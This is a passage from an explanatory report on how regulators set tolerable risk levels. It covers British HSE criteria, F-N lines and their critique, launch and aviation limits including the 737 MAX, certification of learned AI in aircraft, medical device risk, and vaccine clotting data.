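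However, this test may not apply in the broadly acceptable region. If the product's risk started at 1 in 2 million, it was already in that region, even though it was killing 170 people a year. HSE assumed in its chemical-site guidance that further measures in this region were not reasonably practicable if the operator followed good practice, though inspectors should at least consider obvious and cheap ones. The 2001 document was stricter and said that firms must still reduce risks wherever reasonably practicable. The stricter rule is much better for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because otherwise the firm could leave 34 deaths a year unprevented on the grounds that each user's risk was small.

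HSE also considers how many people would be at risk when it advises on new housing near chemical plants. It generally advises against a significant development if residents would face a risk above 10 in a million a year. Below 1 in a million, it raises no safety objection, however many people would live there. Between these limits, it looks more closely at the number of residents, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed, so population size can decide a borderline case.

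American agencies seem to have gone further in practice. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, reviewed 132 federal decisions on whether to regulate substances that cause cancer. For each decision, they looked for the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed and the expected number of cancers in the whole population. They also tried to find the level of risk above which agencies always acted and the level below which agencies never acted.

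When few cancers were expected in total, agencies never acted on an individual lifetime risk below 1 in 10,000 and always acted on one above about 4 in 1,000. When the whole country was exposed, these thresholds fell to 1 in a million and about 3 in 10,000. Between the two thresholds, the decision depended mainly on cost, and agencies regulated only when saving a life cost less than about $2 million.

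These are lifetime risks, while HSE's limits are annual. Spread over 70 years, a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 700,000 a year, close to HSE's broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million. A lifetime risk of 1 in a million is only 1 in 70 million a year. The American agencies and HSE therefore tolerated much the same risk for small populations, but the American threshold for nationwide exposures was about 70 times stricter than HSE's. Among the 230 million Americans of the time, that threshold allowed at most three or four cancers a year, compared with 230 deaths a year at HSE's level.

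The pattern is suggestive but less firm than the thresholds imply. In the 58 cases where Travis and colleagues knew both the individual risk and the population size, they found no strong link between the number of people exposed and the likelihood of regulation. The trend appeared when they plotted individual risk against the total number of cancers, and they had to add 19 workplace decisions to cover small groups at high risk. All but six of the decisions in that graph dated from 1980 or later, so it mostly describes a single administration. Nearly a third of the estimates of population risk multiplied the risk to the most exposed person by the number of people, which overstates the total if most people are less exposed.

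The agencies' own writing is better evidence of their reasoning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, although the nearest residents faced a relatively high risk. It explained that it might have acted if "risk to the most exposed individuals were the only criterion", but the expected number of deaths in the whole population was tiny. The agency also suggested thresholds for ignoring a lifetime risk: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 for small populations, and 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million for large ones.

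Lawyers call such a threshold "de minimis", from a maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes these thresholds as widespread in American risk regulation. The EPA's suggestion shows that whether a risk counts as a trifle can depend on how many people are exposed. An uncomfortable consequence is that the people near the phosphorus plants would have had stronger protection from the same individual risk if there had been more of them.

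### Accidents that kill many people at once

For the second concern, many deaths in one event, engineers draw a line that a system's F-N curve must stay below. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook from the Dutch technical university, the line has the form:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, and C sets the line's height. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the line is straight and has a slope of −α. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if α is 1, and a hundred times rarer if α is 2. Engineers call the second rule risk-averse because it gives extra weight to large disasters. The line's height and steepness vary by hazard, and the textbook gives industrial sites in the Netherlands as one example.

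In 2001 HSE gave only one point for such a line. It regarded the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk remaining after safety improvements to be just tolerable. HSE warned that the criterion applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit other risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a football stadium.

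In its guidance on chemical sites, HSE later drew a line through this point with a slope of −1, which makes C equal to 0.01. The right-hand column below shows the results if HSE had used a slope of −2 through the same point, which would make C equal to 0.5.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency, slope −1 | Highest frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 2 years |
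| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 200 years |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 5,000 years |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 20,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 2 million years |

The steeper line is twenty times stricter for an accident that kills 1,000 people but fifty times more lenient for one that kills a single person. Whether a slope of −2 is more cautious therefore depends on where the regulator fixes the line.

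Neither line is much help in judging a national product that kills people one at a time. A product that caused 340 deaths a year, each in a separate accident, would meet HSE's criterion. If the regulator extended the line down to single deaths with a slope of −1, the product would exceed it by a factor of 34,000, but a national bus network would probably exceed it too. HSE's line covers one factory and the people around it, and it doesn't indicate how many deaths to expect when a whole country uses something.

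### The objection to F-N lines

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that criterion FN-lines can give unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent. They would rather minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents.

This method can lead to unreasonable conclusions because the verdict depends only on the point where a system's curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. For example, two factories could both be just tolerable under HSE's line with a slope of −1. The first has only one kind of accident, which kills exactly 50 people once in 5,000 years. The second can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve follows the line over that whole range. The first has 0.01 expected deaths a year and the second about 0.075, so both get the same verdict although the second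 is more than seven times as deadly.

The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines two systems. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example in which accidents killing n or more people may happen at most 1/n times a year. One system kills 10 people every 10 years and another kills 100 people every 100 years. Each is just tolerable by itself, so the two together ought to be just tolerable under a doubled allowance of 2/n. But together they have 0.11 accidents a year killing 10 or more people, against an allowance of 0.2, and 0.01 a year killing 100 or more, against 0.02. At its worst point the pair uses only 55% of its allowance, so its owner could let accidents become 80% more frequent and still pass.

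If the regulator instead judged the pair as one system under the original allowance of 1/n, the pair would fail, because 0.11 is more than 0.1. The same accidents pass easily or fail depending on how someone groups them. This is worse than Baybutt's example of a company that splits its plant in two to meet a limit on total risk. In that example the allowance was wrong for the combined plant, but here even an allowance that grows in proportion gives the wrong answer.

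Defenders of F-N lines reply mainly that the lines are useful. HSE conceded that the method had drawbacks but found it helpful "in the absence of much else", if used sensibly. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a hydropower journal, describes F-N charts as the most widely used criteria among authorities that explicitly consider risk in dam safety decisions. Grouping is also less of a problem for dams, since people can usually agree on what counts as one dam.

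A more substantial reply is that a large accident can do more damage than many small ones that together kill as many people. Engineers at a 2023 workshop of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) accepted this, noting the extra cost and disruption to society, but agreed that F-N curves were not an appropriate way to represent it. They suggested counting the extra cost in the risk analysis itself.

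A regulator can give extra weight to large accidents without the inconsistency, and so can still accept Evans and Verlander's argument. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* reports that its advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a mild version in 1980, with a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient is used as an exponent, an accident that kills n people counts as n^1.2 deaths, so 100 deaths count as about 251. In the example from Evans and Høj, the first system scores about 1.6 a year and the second about 2.5, and their combined score is 4.1 however they are grouped.

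HSE moved some way towards them. Its chemical-site guidance noted that recent research had questioned the use of explicit formulas that give extra weight to deaths in large accidents, and told inspectors to use expected deaths as their guide. The case for using expected deaths is stronger for software than for factories, because nobody has settled whether two versions of a program, or two products built on the same model, are one system or two.

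### Two limits at once: rocket launches

American rules for commercial space launches limit both the total risk to the public and the risk to each person. Section 450.101 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits each launch to 0.0001 expected casualties among the public, and limits each member of the public's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 in a million. A casualty means a death or a serious injury. Separate limits cover people in aircraft and workers at neighbouring launch sites.

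Which limit matters depends on how many people are under the flight path. If 50 people each faced the maximum individual risk, the total would be 0.00005 expected casualties and the launch could go ahead. With 100 people, the total would reach its limit. If the rocket flew over a city of a million people, all at equal risk, each could face no more than 1 in 10 billion, which is 10,000 times stricter than the individual limit. If the launch exceeded that, the operator would have to choose another route or a more reliable rocket, even though no resident was in much danger.

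Both limits apply to a single launch, so they do not cap the total risk over a year. A company that launches 100 times a year from the same place could expose the same neighbour to a 1-in-10,000 chance of death or serious injury every year and still comply on each launch. The equivalent for an AI system would be a limit on the risk per conversation or per trip, with no limit on the number of conversations or trips.

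### From a national cap to a limit per user

A regulator can use the same two-part method for a product with many users. Let D be the highest number of expected deaths a year that the regulator will allow in the whole country, L the highest yearly risk it will allow for any one person, and N the number of users. If the risk is equal for everyone, then:

limit per user = the smaller of L and D ÷ N

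The individual limit is stricter when N is below D ÷ L, and the national cap is stricter when N is above it. The table uses an invented cap of 10 deaths a year and an invented individual limit of 1 in a million, which put the crossover at N = 10 million.

| Users | National cap ÷ users | Limit per user | Deaths a year at that limit | Deaths if the risk stays at 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
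| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million | 10 | 300 |

The firm need not change anything when its users increase from 1 million to 10 million, but at 100 million it must make the product ten times safer or exceed the cap. A product could therefore become unlawful because it grew popular, without any change to its code. That seems harsh on the firm, but the cap would prevent 90 extra deaths, and a firm with ten times the customers can usually afford to spend more on safety.

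Stanley and colleagues warn against a mistake that resembles this calculation. Some engineers take a tolerable individual risk of 1 in 100,000 and divide it by ten when ten people are exposed. This is wrong because each person's entitlement to protection does not depend on how many others share the danger. The formula above keeps L fixed and divides only the cap on total deaths among the users.

In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern nuclear reactors. With 20 reactors, each could have no more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of such an accident per year, and with 50, no more than 1 in 500,000. By 1992 HSE had gone back to a limit for each plant, because new stations would be approved one at a time, possibly for competing companies, and nobody knew how safe future designs would be. It still thought there must be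 some maximum number of reactors.

The same difficulties would arise with software. If the cap of 10 deaths applied to each firm, two rivals with 50 million users each would be allowed 20 deaths in total, while a single firm with 100 million users would be allowed only 10. The regulator would do better to cap the whole class of products and give every firm the same limit per user. If a new competitor then brought in more users, the limit per user would fall for every firm, including those whose products had not changed.

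A fixed cap also does not account for what people gain when more of them use the product. The NRC's advisory committee avoided this problem in 1980 by tying its limit to the electricity produced. According to NRC records, it proposed rejecting any plant expected to cause more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours and set a goal of fewer than two. The same records give an estimate of 10 to 200 deaths from the pollution of a coal plant with the same output. Under such a rule, the permitted deaths double when output doubles, so the regulator limits deaths per unit of benefit but not the total.

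If a firm exactly meets the cap of 10 expected deaths a year, and the deaths are independent, more than 10 people will still die in about 42% of years. A regulator who punished firms whenever deaths exceeded 10 would therefore often punish firms that had met the cap. To be 95% sure of having no more than 10 deaths in a year, a firm would have to lower the expected number to about six.

The individual limit is still necessary when the population is large. A product with 100 million users meets the cap if its average risk is 1 in 10 million, but all 10 expected deaths might be among 100,000 vulnerable users. Each would face a risk of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times this example's individual limit of 1 in 1 million. Applying that limit to the most exposed group would force the firm to reduce the group's expected deaths from 10 to 0.1, even though the national total already met the cap.

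The cap also does not prevent a catastrophe, because a rare fault that killed every user at once could still have expected deaths within the cap. To rule that out, the regulator would need a third limit, on the chance of very large events, and would have to treat all copies that could fail from the same cause as one system.

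## The one-in-a-billion figure in aviation

If a fault could bring down an airliner, its designers must normally show that the fault will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This limit applies to each of many possible faults separately, so it is not the overall chance that an airliner crashes. Regulators do not accept the number alone as proof of safety.

### How regulators arrived at the figure

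*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance to manufacturers, recounts how British regulators decided in the 1960s how safe Concorde's systems should be. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly 10% of these came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted such hazards to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours.

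An aircraft's systems can fail catastrophically in many ways, and the regulators found it impractical to check that all of these together stayed below the total. They therefore assumed that there were no more than 100 and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1 million × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour, or 10^−9

Each of the 100 is a "failure condition", a hazardous state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. Losing every cockpit display while flying in cloud counts as one failure condition, no matter how many different faults could lead to it.

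The FAA adopted the figure in *System Design Analysis* (1982) and has kept it since. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) derives it from a different accident rate, about four per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. If systems caused 10% of those accidents, they caused four per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted an improvement, so they set the objective at less than one per 10 million hours. The two accounts start from accident rates that differ by a factor of four but reach the same figure, so it depends more on round numbers than on precise accident data.

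The figure also depends on the assumption that an aircraft has 100 failure conditions. An aircraft with 300, each at its limit, could have a severe accident caused by its systems every 3.3 million hours, and the FAA's objectives for catastrophic failures don't cap the total. The FAA defends the figure mainly by pointing to the acceptable service record of aircraft that met it and the other design rules.

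### The scale from minor to catastrophic

The worse the effect of a failure condition, the rarer it must be. The last column gives the highest average probability that the FAA allows.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency in words | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
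| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

Manufacturers do not have to prove the probability figure for minor conditions. The limits for other conditions are approximate because data on component failure rates are seldom precise. The FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

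"Multiple" deaths means two or more. A fault that killed one passenger but left the aircraft able to land safely would normally count as hazardous rather than catastrophic, and the FAA would allow it to happen a hundred times as often. By the same standard, a system that kills people one at a time, as a car usually does when it hits a pedestrian, would fall under the looser limit of 1 in 10 million.

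The average risk per flight hour can also depend on the length of the flight. *Normalized Average Probability*, on the mathematics website MathPages, compares two systems on an aircraft that makes 10-hour flights. One is equally dangerous throughout the flight, while the other is dangerous only in the first 30 minutes. Each has a 1-in-100-million chance of causing a crash per flight, so each averages one in a billion per hour. On an aircraft that makes 2-hour flights, the first system still averages one in a billion, but the second averages five in a billion, because the aircraft takes off five times as often for the same number of hours.

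The FAA's 2024 guidance prevents manufacturers from averaging such a risk over the hours of a long flight. If a fault can occur only in one phase, such as take-off, they must calculate the hourly risk as though the flight lasted one hour. The second system's risk would then count as ten in a billion per hour on either aircraft, ten times the limit.

### The words and the number

The FAA defines an "extremely improbable" failure condition as one that is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. Whether a failure condition meets this definition depends on how much the fleet flies, but the limit of one in a billion per flight hour is the same for every fleet.

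Suppose all the aircraft of one type will fly 50 million hours in total before they retire. A single failure condition at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would produce 0.05 expected events, or about a 5% chance of at least one, so it is reasonable not to expect any. If the type sold better and the fleet flew 500 million hours, the same condition would produce 0.5 expected events, or about a 39% chance of at least one. To bring the chance back to 5%, the designers would have to make the failure ten times rarer, though the numerical limit would not require it.

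The expected events also add up across an aircraft's failure conditions. If the aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the one-in-a-billion limit, the fleet would have 5 expected disasters in its 50 million hours, and a better than 99% chance of at least one. This is why the FAA warns that its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". The figures also cover only failures of the aircraft's systems, which caused a tenth of severe accidents by the Concorde estimate. At the accident rate that the British regulators assumed, anyone who read one in a billion as the chance of a crash per hour would have understated the risk by a factor of a thousand.

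The wording of the standard takes priority over the number when the two disagree. A manufacturer whose calculation gives one in a billion still fails the standard if experience shows that the fault can occur. The FAA usually considers a calculation insufficient by itself because its inputs are uncertain, so it also wants engineering judgement. In 1982 it likewise described its numerical methods as a supplement to the judgement of its own pilots and engineers.

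### The same rates on American roads

These limits would permit far more deaths if applied to driving, because people spend more time in cars. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At an assumed average speed of 32 miles an hour, that takes 100 billion hours, or 2,000 times the hours flown by the aircraft fleet in the example over its whole life.

| Rate per hour | What the rate limits in aviation | Expected events in 50 million flight hours | Expected events in a year of US driving |
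|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | One catastrophic failure condition | 0.05 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | One hazardous condition, or 100 catastrophic ones together | 5 | 10,000 |

At 40 miles an hour there would be 80 billion hours, and the figures in the last column would fall to 80 and 8,000.

A fault that caused 100 fatal crashes a year, all in the same way, would lead to a recall, even though it would meet aviation's strictest numerical limit. The verbal standard would be much harder to meet. To have a 95% chance of never occurring in ten years of American driving, a fault would need a rate of at most about 1 in 20 trillion hours, which is 20,000 times stricter than one in a billion per hour.

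About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or one for every 2.5 million hours of driving. If automated cars did all this driving and had one fatal crash per 10 million hours from all causes, with one death per crash, they would cut deaths by three quarters, to about 10,000 a year. But the same rate would be a very lax limit for a single fault, because four such faults could kill as many people as human drivers do now.

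Hours are also a better unit for airliners than for cars. MathPages notes that large airliners cruise at about the same speed, roughly 550 miles an hour, so a risk per hour converts directly to a risk per mile. Car speeds vary more, and a car in a traffic jam may take an hour to cover five miles. Some researchers propose using the aviation figure for advanced AI models, but the risk from those models would need a different unit.

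### No single failure may be catastrophic

A low probability never justifies a design in which one failure can destroy the aircraft. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single component may fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure the result is not catastrophic. Even a part that failed only once in 100 billion hours would normally need a backup. Designers may disregard a failure only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, and they may not use a probability to make that case.

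The FAA counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers, and each fails on 1 in 1,000 one-hour flights. If their failures are independent, all three fail on 1 in a billion flights, which just meets the limit. But suppose that 1 in 1,000 of each computer's failures comes from a programming mistake that all three share. All three would then fail on about 1 in a million flights, a thousand times the limit. The FAA would reject the design even without this calculation, because it would treat the shared mistake as a single failure.

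Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. A standby pump might break, for example, leaving the main pump without a backup until the next check. The FAA tells manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical, and otherwise to limit how long they last. One accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below 1 in 1,000. A pump that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

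Many unsupervised AI systems would have difficulty meeting this rule. If one model reads the camera images, decides where to go and checks whether that decision was safe, a mistake in the model may cause all three to fail at once.

### The pilot as a backup, and the 737 MAX

Aircraft designers may count on the crew to deal with some failures if they can show that the aircraft will alert the pilots, that the pilots will recognise the problem, and that the pilots can reasonably be expected to act in time. The analysis may then assume that the pilots respond successfully. It includes no figure for the chance that they fail to, because the FAA does not consider such estimates feasible. A mistaken assumption about pilots can therefore put a fault in the wrong class without changing any of the calculated probabilities.

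Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software received a false reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of this software in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it.

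That classification loosened the numerical limit by a factor of 10,000, from 1 in a billion hours to 1 in 100,000. It also meant the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply, so the software could depend on one sensor. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours, a major condition that occurs at the maximum allowed rate happens 500 times. If pilots fail to recover from 1 in 100 of these events, five aircraft crash.

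Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in 2020. In response, the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on clearly documenting how systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond.

A regulator can use similar arithmetic to estimate the risk to a fleet after a defect comes to light:

expected further crashes = hours left to fly × rate of the fault × chance that the fault leads to a crash

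A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 20 more years will fly 60 million hours. If a fault occurs once in a million hours and one in ten occurrences causes a crash, the regulator should expect six more crashes unless someone fixes the fault. But a repair might take three months, and the expected number of crashes in that time is only 0.075. The regulator might therefore let the aircraft keep flying until the repair is done, even though the fault is intolerable in the long run. Both rates are very uncertain after only one accident. Regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying after the crash in Indonesia, with new instructions for pilots, and a second crash followed.

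Engineers who adapt a supervised design to run unsupervised would have to reclassify every failure they had considered harmless on the assumption that a person would correct it. Some faults would move from major to catastrophic even though the machine itself had not changed. The limit on how often those faults may occur would become 10,000 times stricter, and the design would now need a backup for them.

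### Why software has no failure rate

The FAA intends its numbers for hazards that engineers can control statistically. For example, a manufacturer can estimate how often a valve will wear out by studying thousands of similar valves. Software does not wear out, but a programming mistake causes trouble whenever the aircraft meets the circumstances that trigger it. Those circumstances may be very rare, and a company would have to test for billions of hours to show that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours.

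By 1982, the FAA was concerned about errors in the software that controlled digital equipment. Manufacturers can test simple devices exhaustively, but a complex system may have too many states to test or even list. For these systems they instead use "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes while they build the system. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011.

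Under DO-178C, the amount of work required depends on how a software failure could affect the aircraft. Engineers classify the failure conditions, then assign the software one of five levels, from A for catastrophic effects to E for none. They must document what the software has to do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test that the code meets it. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. For example, if a program opens a valve when the pressure is high and a pump is off, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes the result.

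A Level A certificate means that the developers did this work, not that anyone measured a failure rate of one in a billion. The method also cannot detect a bad requirement. For example, software that correctly implements a requirement to rely on one sensor may pass every test.

### Systems that learn from data

Learned systems lack the usual link between requirements and code. Engineers train a neural network on examples, which produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that nobody can trace those weights back to the requirements for the aircraft. An engineer can test every line of the program that runs the network and still not know whether it will mistake a taxiway for a runway in low sun. Engineers also have difficulty listing the ways the network might fail, which is the first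 step in any analysis of failure conditions.

High accuracy in tests does not solve the problem. Engineers must also establish a model's limits, including how it behaves in rare weather or with incomplete sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Training examples are likely to be scarcest in these situations.

The FAA expects to keep its general regulations for learned systems, so a catastrophic failure would still have to be extremely improbable. But it considers its existing software guidance inadequate for showing that a learned system meets this standard. Its roadmap suggests extensive stress tests of the learned component, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft. It also proposes starting with experimental aircraft, small drones, and functions whose failure would have only minor effects, before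 moving to more critical uses. Meanwhile, the agency works out requirements with companies one project at a time.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, still found uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on the problem since 2019 and opened a draft standard for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE has also listed the end of 2026.

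The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed guidance. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) distinguishes systems that assist a person (Level 1), systems that act under human oversight (Level 2) and systems that operate with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). Its March 2024 guidance covered Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 it released a draft that extends to Level 3, including operations with no human user present, and to systems that learn by trial and error. EASA has also applied its earlier guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product.

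Binding European rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. By September 2026 it was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA insists that using AI cannot lower safety expectations, and it asks for evidence about the training data, the model's robustness and its performance in service. It also cautions that a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role.

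A designer does not always have to prove that the learned part of a system is safe. EASA would not necessarily require approval of an AI tool used on the ground if someone fully and independently verified its output. By the same logic, a conventional program on the aircraft might check each route that a neural network proposed and reject any that came too close to terrain. The safety case would then rest mainly on the checking program, which engineers could certify in the usual way. But this works only if they can specify in advance which outputs are dangerous, and that is much harder for a conversation than for a route through mountains, where it is feasible.

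Safety assurance is also difficult for systems that change. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed once in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing as they operate. It regards learning systems as a research topic because nobody can examine each version before it flies. A learned system can be updated, but every new version must go through safety assurance again, which limits how often a manufacturer can release one.

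## Medical devices and medicines: risk weighed against benefit

In medicine, the acceptable risk depends on how much the patient stands to gain, so there is no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. Doctors use treatments that kill some patients because the disease would kill more. ISO 14971, the main international standard on the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels" (International Organization for Standardization, 2019).

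### How a manufacturer sets its own limit

The process covers a device from its first design to its disposal. ISO includes electric shock, radiation, weak data security and confusing controls among the hazards. BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* describes the main tasks: manufacturers identify the hazards, assess the risk from each, control the risks where needed, and monitor whether the controls work. A risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

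The table follows one hazard of an invented infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate.

| Step | Invented infusion pump |
|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | A nurse types 50 instead of 5, and the pump delivers ten times the right dose |
| Estimate the risk | This happens in 1 in 10,000 infusions and kills 1 in 100 of those patients, so the chance of death is 1 in 1 million per infusion |
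| Judge it against the criterion | The company allows at most 1 death in 10 million infusions, so the pump fails |
| Reduce the risk | New software refuses doses above a limit for each drug, which stops 95% of the errors and lowers the risk to 1 in 20 million |
| Check for new risks | In 1 in 50,000 infusions the patient urgently needs more than the limit, and the delay kills 1 in 500 of them, which adds 1 in 25 million |
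| Judge the total | The two risks together come to about 1 in 11 million, so the pump passes |

Whether the pump passes depends on the limit the company chose. A rival that allowed 1 death per million infusions could have sold the original version. The limit is also set per infusion, so it stays the same however many pumps the company sells. In a year with 100 million infusions, the improved pump would kill about nine people and still meet the limit.

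The benefit to patients matters most when a device fails its criterion. According to Mitigon's *ISO 14971:2019*, a guide to the standard, a manufacturer that cannot practicably reduce the risk further must assess whether the medical benefits outweigh it. Suppose the company could not add dose limits because its patients' needs vary too much. The pump would still kill 1 patient in every million infusions. But if nurses adjusting drips by hand kill 5 per million, the pump would prevent 4 deaths per million infusions, and the company could justify selling it.

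Manufacturers can write very different criteria for acceptable risk. One example from the Johner Institute, a consultancy, is a rule that no device may carry a risk of death, which the institute notes could keep some devices off the market. Another is that manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible regardless of cost, which the institute says regulation already requires. This rule is stricter than the British ALARP test, which takes cost into account.

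### The same death rate in a cancer drug and a vaccine

Suppose, using invented figures, that a cancer drug and a vaccine each kill 1 in 100 people who receive them. The cancer would kill 50% of patients without the drug and 30% with it. The vaccine prevents every death from an infection that would otherwise kill 1 in 10,000 people.

| Per million people | Cancer drug | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the disease without treatment | 500,000 | 100 |
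| Deaths from the disease with treatment | 300,000 | 0 |
| Deaths caused by the treatment | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Net effect | 190,000 lives saved | 9,900 lives lost |

The drug saves 20 people for each one it kills. To match that ratio, the vaccine could kill no more than 1 person in 200,000.

Even a favourable ratio of benefit to risk may not be enough to justify a vaccine. Most of the people it kills would not have died of the infection, whereas a cancer patient who dies of the treatment already had an even chance of dying of the disease. Cancer patients can also often stop taking a drug when side effects appear, but a vaccination cannot be reversed. Governments recommend vaccines to whole populations, and a 1 in 200,000 risk of death among 200 million people means 1,000 deaths. The vaccine would save 20,000 others, but nobody could tell who they were.

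The comparison also depends on what else is available. If another vaccine prevented the same infection and killed nobody, officials would have no reason to accept even 1 death in 200,000.

### Clotting deaths after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

American officials faced such a choice in 2021. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February. On 13 April the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause after six recipients developed blood clots in the brain's veins together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot (CDC, 2021). They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

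*Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports the cases among people who received the vaccine by the end of August 2021, including clots in other parts of the body.

| Group | Doses | Clotting cases | Deaths | Deaths per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–29 | 1.09 million | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Women 30–39 | 1.04 million | 11 | 2 | 1.9 |
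| Women 40–49 | 1.11 million | 10 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Women 50–64 | 2.00 million | 9 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Women 65 and over | 1.10 million | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Men 18–49 | 4.40 million | 12 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Men 50 and over | 3.34 million | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 14.08 million | 54 | 8 | 0.6 |

The average risk of death was 0.6 micromorts per dose, less than the ordinary risk from external causes on a single day. For women in their thirties it was about three times the average, though that figure depends on only two deaths. (A CDC (2021) presentation counted nine deaths by 2 December, or 0.57 per million doses.)

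To measure benefit, Oliver and colleagues estimated how many COVID-19 hospital admissions a million vaccinations would prevent over 180 days. They compared Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with the mRNA vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna. The side effects below include Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder) and myocarditis (inflammation of the heart).

| Group | Admissions prevented, Johnson & Johnson | Side effects, Johnson & Johnson | Admissions prevented, mRNA | Side effects, mRNA |
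|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 3,729 | 8 clotting, 5 Guillain-Barré | 4,700 | 2 myocarditis |
| Men 18–49 | 2,421 | 3 clotting, 6 Guillain-Barré | 3,052 | 13 myocarditis |
| Women 65 and over | 24,149 | 2 clotting, 9 Guillain-Barré | 27,962 | None |
| Men 65 and over | 32,801 | 8 Guillain-Barré | 37,980 | 1 myocarditis |

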